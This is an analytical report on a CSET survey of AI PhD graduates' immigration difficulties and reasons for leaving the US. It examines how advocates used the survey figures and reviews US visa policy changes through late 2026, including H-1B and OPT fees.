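Sixty percent of the non-citizens working in the United States (about 41 of 69) reported "significant difficulties" with the US immigration system. Allowing for chance, the true share lies between about 48 and 70 percent. Some described the difficulties in their own words, complaining about high costs, long waits, poor information, excessive requirements, hostile staff and limits on how long people could stay.

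Of those 41, 78 percent (about 32 people) said the difficulties had made them more likely to leave. The immigration brief's summary gives 77 percent, a difference of less than one person. Everyone who answered was still in the United States, because CSET asked people only about the country where they worked. The 60 percent therefore excludes anyone whom visa problems had already driven out, and it may understate how many foreign graduates run into trouble. The respondents who said they were more likely to leave had not yet done so, and "more likely" could mean anything from a passing thought to a firm plan.

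Among the 24 respondents who worked in another country without being its citizens, only 3 (12 percent) reported difficulties there. The gap between them and non-citizens in the United States is too large to be explained by chance, even though the interval for the smaller group runs from 4 to 31 percent. But the comparison doesn't establish that other countries treat the same people better, because the two groups differ in other ways. Non-citizens in the United States had usually dealt with its immigration system since the start of the PhD, while most leavers had been abroad for only a few years. The 11 Americans among the leavers also probably make up nearly half of the 24, and an American moving to London or Singapore may well have an easier time than an Indian or Chinese citizen would.

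### Why the leavers left

CSET asked the 43 leavers to give their main reasons for leaving in their own words, and then to rate a list of possible reasons as extremely, somewhat or not at all relevant.

| Reason | Named unprompted | Rated extremely relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 50% | 57% |
| Jobs or research abroad | 35% | 60% |
| US immigration system | 23% | 33% |

The 33 percent is 14 people, with an interval of about 20 to 48 percent. Another 26 percent called the immigration system somewhat relevant, for a total of 59 percent, or about 25 people. The 23 percent figure from unprompted answers is about 10 people if all 43 answered.

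A gap like this between prompted and unprompted answers is normal. People who write down their main reasons tend to stop after one or two, and a list reminds them of others. Respondents also rated each item separately, so they could call immigration relevant without ranking it against a job offer or a sick parent. The list raised the figure for jobs even more than the figure for immigration. The open question came first, so the list can't have influenced the answers to it. That makes 23 percent the better estimate of the share who left mainly because of immigration. The 59 percent figure is closer to the share for whom it played any part.

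CSET asked the 25 or so people in that wider group what problems they had faced. Sixty-eight percent had had visa or status problems themselves, 44 percent had a spouse or relative who did, and 28 percent had both. A fifth said their concerns didn't involve a specific visa problem. The brief's summary applies the 44 percent figure for family visa problems to non-citizens still working in the United States, but the body gives it only for people who had left, so the summary probably names the wrong group.

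### How advocates have used the figures

These numbers soon became part of the argument for reform. Zwetsloot (2021), a co-author of the immigration brief, wrote in *Winning the Tech Talent Competition*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that around 60 percent of "international" AI PhDs who left had considered immigration issues relevant. The word "international" is wrong, since about 11 of the 43 leavers were US citizens.

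The error probably makes his case look weaker than it is. Few Americans would leave because of US immigration rules, unless a foreign spouse couldn't get a visa. If none of the 11 Americans thought immigration relevant, then 25 of the 32 non-citizens did, or 78 percent.

Zwetsloot also infers from the survey that reform "could significantly boost" retention, and he states outright in a chart heading that it would help keep more US-trained scientists and engineers. These claims are harder to defend, because people who named visa trouble as a reason for leaving might have left anyway. Many leavers had more than one strong reason, since the three "extremely relevant" figures add up to 150 percent. The briefs don't report how many of the 14 people who rated immigration extremely relevant said the same about family or a job.

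The survey gives a rough upper limit on the effect. If all 14 were non-citizens and would have stayed under better rules, the share of non-citizens working in the United States would have been 83 percent instead of 70. If half would have stayed, it would have been 77 percent.

The respondents probably overrepresent non-citizens who left, so the effect among AI PhDs in general would be smaller. If about 20 percent of foreign graduates leave within five years, and immigration was decisive for 14 in every 32 of them, reform could raise the stay rate by about 9 percentage points at most. Counting people who called immigration only somewhat relevant would raise this ceiling, but a "somewhat relevant" factor seems unlikely to have decided many of those moves.

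In the brief itself, Aiken and colleagues concluded more cautiously that reform might keep some people who would otherwise leave, but that others would leave anyway. About 40 percent of those who left said the immigration system had played no part in their decision.

In March 2025, Oschinski, Feldgoise and colleagues (2025) also used the survey's findings in *Strengthening America's AI Workforce*, their advice to the White House on the government's AI Action Plan. Two of the four worked at CSET, one at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours more skilled immigration, and one at an immigration law firm. They wrote that a third of the AI PhDs who left had found immigration constraints highly relevant, but did not mention that this was 14 people. Their footnote cites a different CSET paper, from three months before the immigration brief, so the number is harder to check.

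The proposal with the clearest support from the survey is to let the spouses of O-1 visa holders work. Some respondents who left the United States cited restrictions on a spouse as a reason, and about 11 had relatives with visa problems. Most of the other proposals, such as recovering more than 300,000 unused green cards, are based on other evidence.

### The effect of green card delays

Measuring the effect of reform requires comparing similar people who faced different rules. Neufeld (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld*, told a congressional committee that each extra year of waiting for a green card lowers the retention rate of new PhDs by more than 5 percentage points, an estimate he took from a 2018 study by Pooja Khosla. If the estimate is right, cutting the wait by two years would raise retention by over 10 points, more than the rough ceiling of 9 points calculated from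 the survey.

The effect can't be that large for every extra year. According to Zwetsloot, an Indian with a PhD in science or engineering who received a job offer in 2021 faced a projected wait of 84 years. At 5 points a year, about 20 years would be enough to reduce the share of Indian graduates who stay to zero. Yet in the federal surveys, 86 percent of Indian graduates from 2017–19 were still in the country in 2023.

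Several things could reconcile these figures. Many people can keep working on a temporary visa while they wait, and they may accept the uncertainty because they would earn much less at home. An extra year may also matter more when the wait is short than when it is already hopelessly long. The graduates of 2017–19 had waited only a few years by 2023, so some may still give up and leave. The 5-point estimate therefore supports the claim that delays drive some PhDs away, but it is a poor basis for predicting how many would stay after a particular reform.

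Visa problems may affect where people work more than whether they leave the country. Universities are exempt from the H-1B cap, and Neufeld cites research by Catalina Amuedo-Dorantes and Delia Furtado on foreign graduates who "settle for academia" because of visa limits, as do Oschinski and colleagues. Neufeld also notes that 7 percent of foreign-born PhDs work in research and development at start-ups, compared with 16 percent of US-born PhDs.

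In the CSET survey, non-citizens who had stayed in the United States listed immigration concerns among their top considerations in choosing a job more often than leavers did. This is partly because a quarter of the leavers were Americans, but the gap also suggests that many people with visa worries look for an employer who can resolve them.

### What graduates thought a country needs

CSET later published the answers to another question from the survey, and they give less support to the case for immigration reform. CSET asked a random half of the respondents to rank five resources by their importance for building a country's pool of AI talent, and 77 percent put a strong university and research system first or second. Government research funding most often came third, domestic science education fourth, and "policies and culture friendly to foreign talent" last.

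The graduates put openness to foreigners at the bottom of their rankings. CSET left the rankings out of the two briefs because fewer people had answered the question. It later published them as further support for its policy recommendations, even though those include easier immigration.

Graduates may still have considered openness important, even though it ranked last of the five items. The items also overlap, because American research universities depend heavily on foreign students and staff. When CSET invited respondents to add other resources, some listed immigration measures such as visa sponsorship.

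Respondents also tended to favour what was close to their own work. More than 75 percent of academics placed government funding in their top three, compared with 50 percent of people in the private sector. A strong private sector was in the top three for 71 percent of private-sector staff and 46 percent of academics. If citizenship has a similar influence, the large number of Americans in the sample would have pushed openness to foreign talent down the list. CSET doesn't report the rankings by citizenship, so this is a guess.

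### The case against more skilled immigration

The strongest objection to expanding skilled immigration concerns American workers, whom the survey didn't try to study. When President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas in September 2025, he said employers had exploited the programme to "replace, rather than supplement, American workers with lower-paid, lower-skilled labor" (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

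This complaint has some basis in the rules. IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), which summarises an October paper by the Congressional Research Service, puts the minimum wage for an entry-level H-1B worker at about the 17th percentile of comparable local wages. Until 2026 the government also chose among applicants by a random lottery, so a modestly paid worker had the same chance as a leading researcher. Critics could add that most foreign AI PhDs already stay in the US, and that graduates who would benefit from easier visas are poor judges of how those visas would harm other people.

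Zwetsloot replies that, in most economic research, skilled immigrants have a neutral or positive effect on the jobs and wages of domestic workers. Foreign students also help pay for Americans' university places. When US physics PhD programmes lost foreign applicants, they shrank instead of admitting more Americans. He accepts that even a little displacement would be concerning, and proposes raising visa fees to pay for more training of domestic students and workers.

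The cheap-labour argument is weakest for AI. In an analysis for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, He and Eckhardt estimate that about 1,000 of the 2024 H-1B recipients worked in AI, excluding university researchers. Their average wage was $150,000, 37 percent above the average for all H-1B holders. This suggests that AI PhDs are a bad example of the abuse that critics describe, although Americans in the same field might have earned even more with less competition.

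Both sides of the visa debate could agree on selecting applicants more carefully. He and Eckhardt calculate that giving visas to the best-paid applicants would have raised the number of AI workers receiving them to 3,330 within the existing cap. That would help AI PhDs and exclude many of the low-paid workers critics object to, but it would also exclude some young researchers at start-ups and others with modest salaries.

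### US rules in late 2026

The survey predates the recent changes to US visa rules. It can help identify which graduates a rule would affect, but it is of little help in estimating how many would leave as a result.

The $100,000 H-1B fee is suspended, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, an American Institute of Physics guide last updated on November 23, 2026. One federal court upheld the fee in December 2025, and another struck it down as an unlawful tax in June 2026. Trump extended the fee for a second year in September, but a third court blocked it within two weeks.

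The fee applied only to workers outside the United States, so graduates who moved directly from a student visa to an H-1B didn't trigger it. Employers of foreign leavers who wanted to return on an H-1B would have had to pay it, and nearly all the leavers in the CSET survey reported some likelihood of moving back. In the fee's first eight months, first-time H-1B petitions for workers abroad from universities and other cap-exempt employers fell by 91 percent, according to IANS. Some employers may have been waiting for the courts to rule.

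A second fee could apply to graduates already in the country. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed charging $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts towards the cap. Since universities are exempt from the cap, the charge would give foreign PhDs one more reason to stay in academia. AIP expects legal challenges, because the law ties such fees to the cost of processing applications.

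A weighted H-1B lottery, which gives applicants one to four entries depending on their wage level, has already replaced the random one. Particle.news' *DHS Finalizes Wage-Weighted H-1B Selection for FY 2027* cites a law firm's estimate that the odds of selection are about 61 percent at the highest level and 31 percent at the second lowest. An applicant's level depends on how their wage compares with others in the same occupation, which Neufeld argues puts new graduates at a disadvantage. In his example, a mid-career acupuncturist on $68,000 ranks ahead of an early-career surgeon on $260,000. AI PhDs with very large offers from technology companies may still do well, but those who join start-ups for less money could struggle.

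The proposed fees for OPT would affect far more of the people in the survey. Of the 69 non-citizens in the United States, 58 (84 percent) had used OPT, including 17 of the 19 with green cards. Universities would have to pay the fees, which would come to $100,000 for a graduate who used all three years. The plan remains a proposal, and DHS took comments on it until early November 2026.

Forecasts of the effect vary widely. IFP's *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) applies estimates from a recent economics paper and predicts that OPT use would fall by 23 to 99 percent. In IFP's own survey, current and recent foreign students were 40 to 80 percent less likely to try to stay under such fees. IFP opposes the plan, and students may overstate their reactions, much as the CSET respondents seem to have overestimated their chances of moving soon. AI PhDs might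 also be less affected than other graduates, because companies that pay them very high salaries could afford to reimburse the university.

The government has also ended automatic extensions of work permits for the spouses of H-1B workers, IANS reports, and proposes to abolish the 60 days that some temporary workers have to find a new job after losing one. In July 2026, DHS set fixed terms of admission for foreign students, who could previously stay for the duration of their studies, according to Law360's *DHS Finalizes Fixed Admission Terms For Foreign Students*. The spousal rule most closely matches what leavers told CSET, since about a quarter of them had relatives with visa problems. It could lead couples to leave the country if both partners want careers, even when the AI researcher's own visa is secure.
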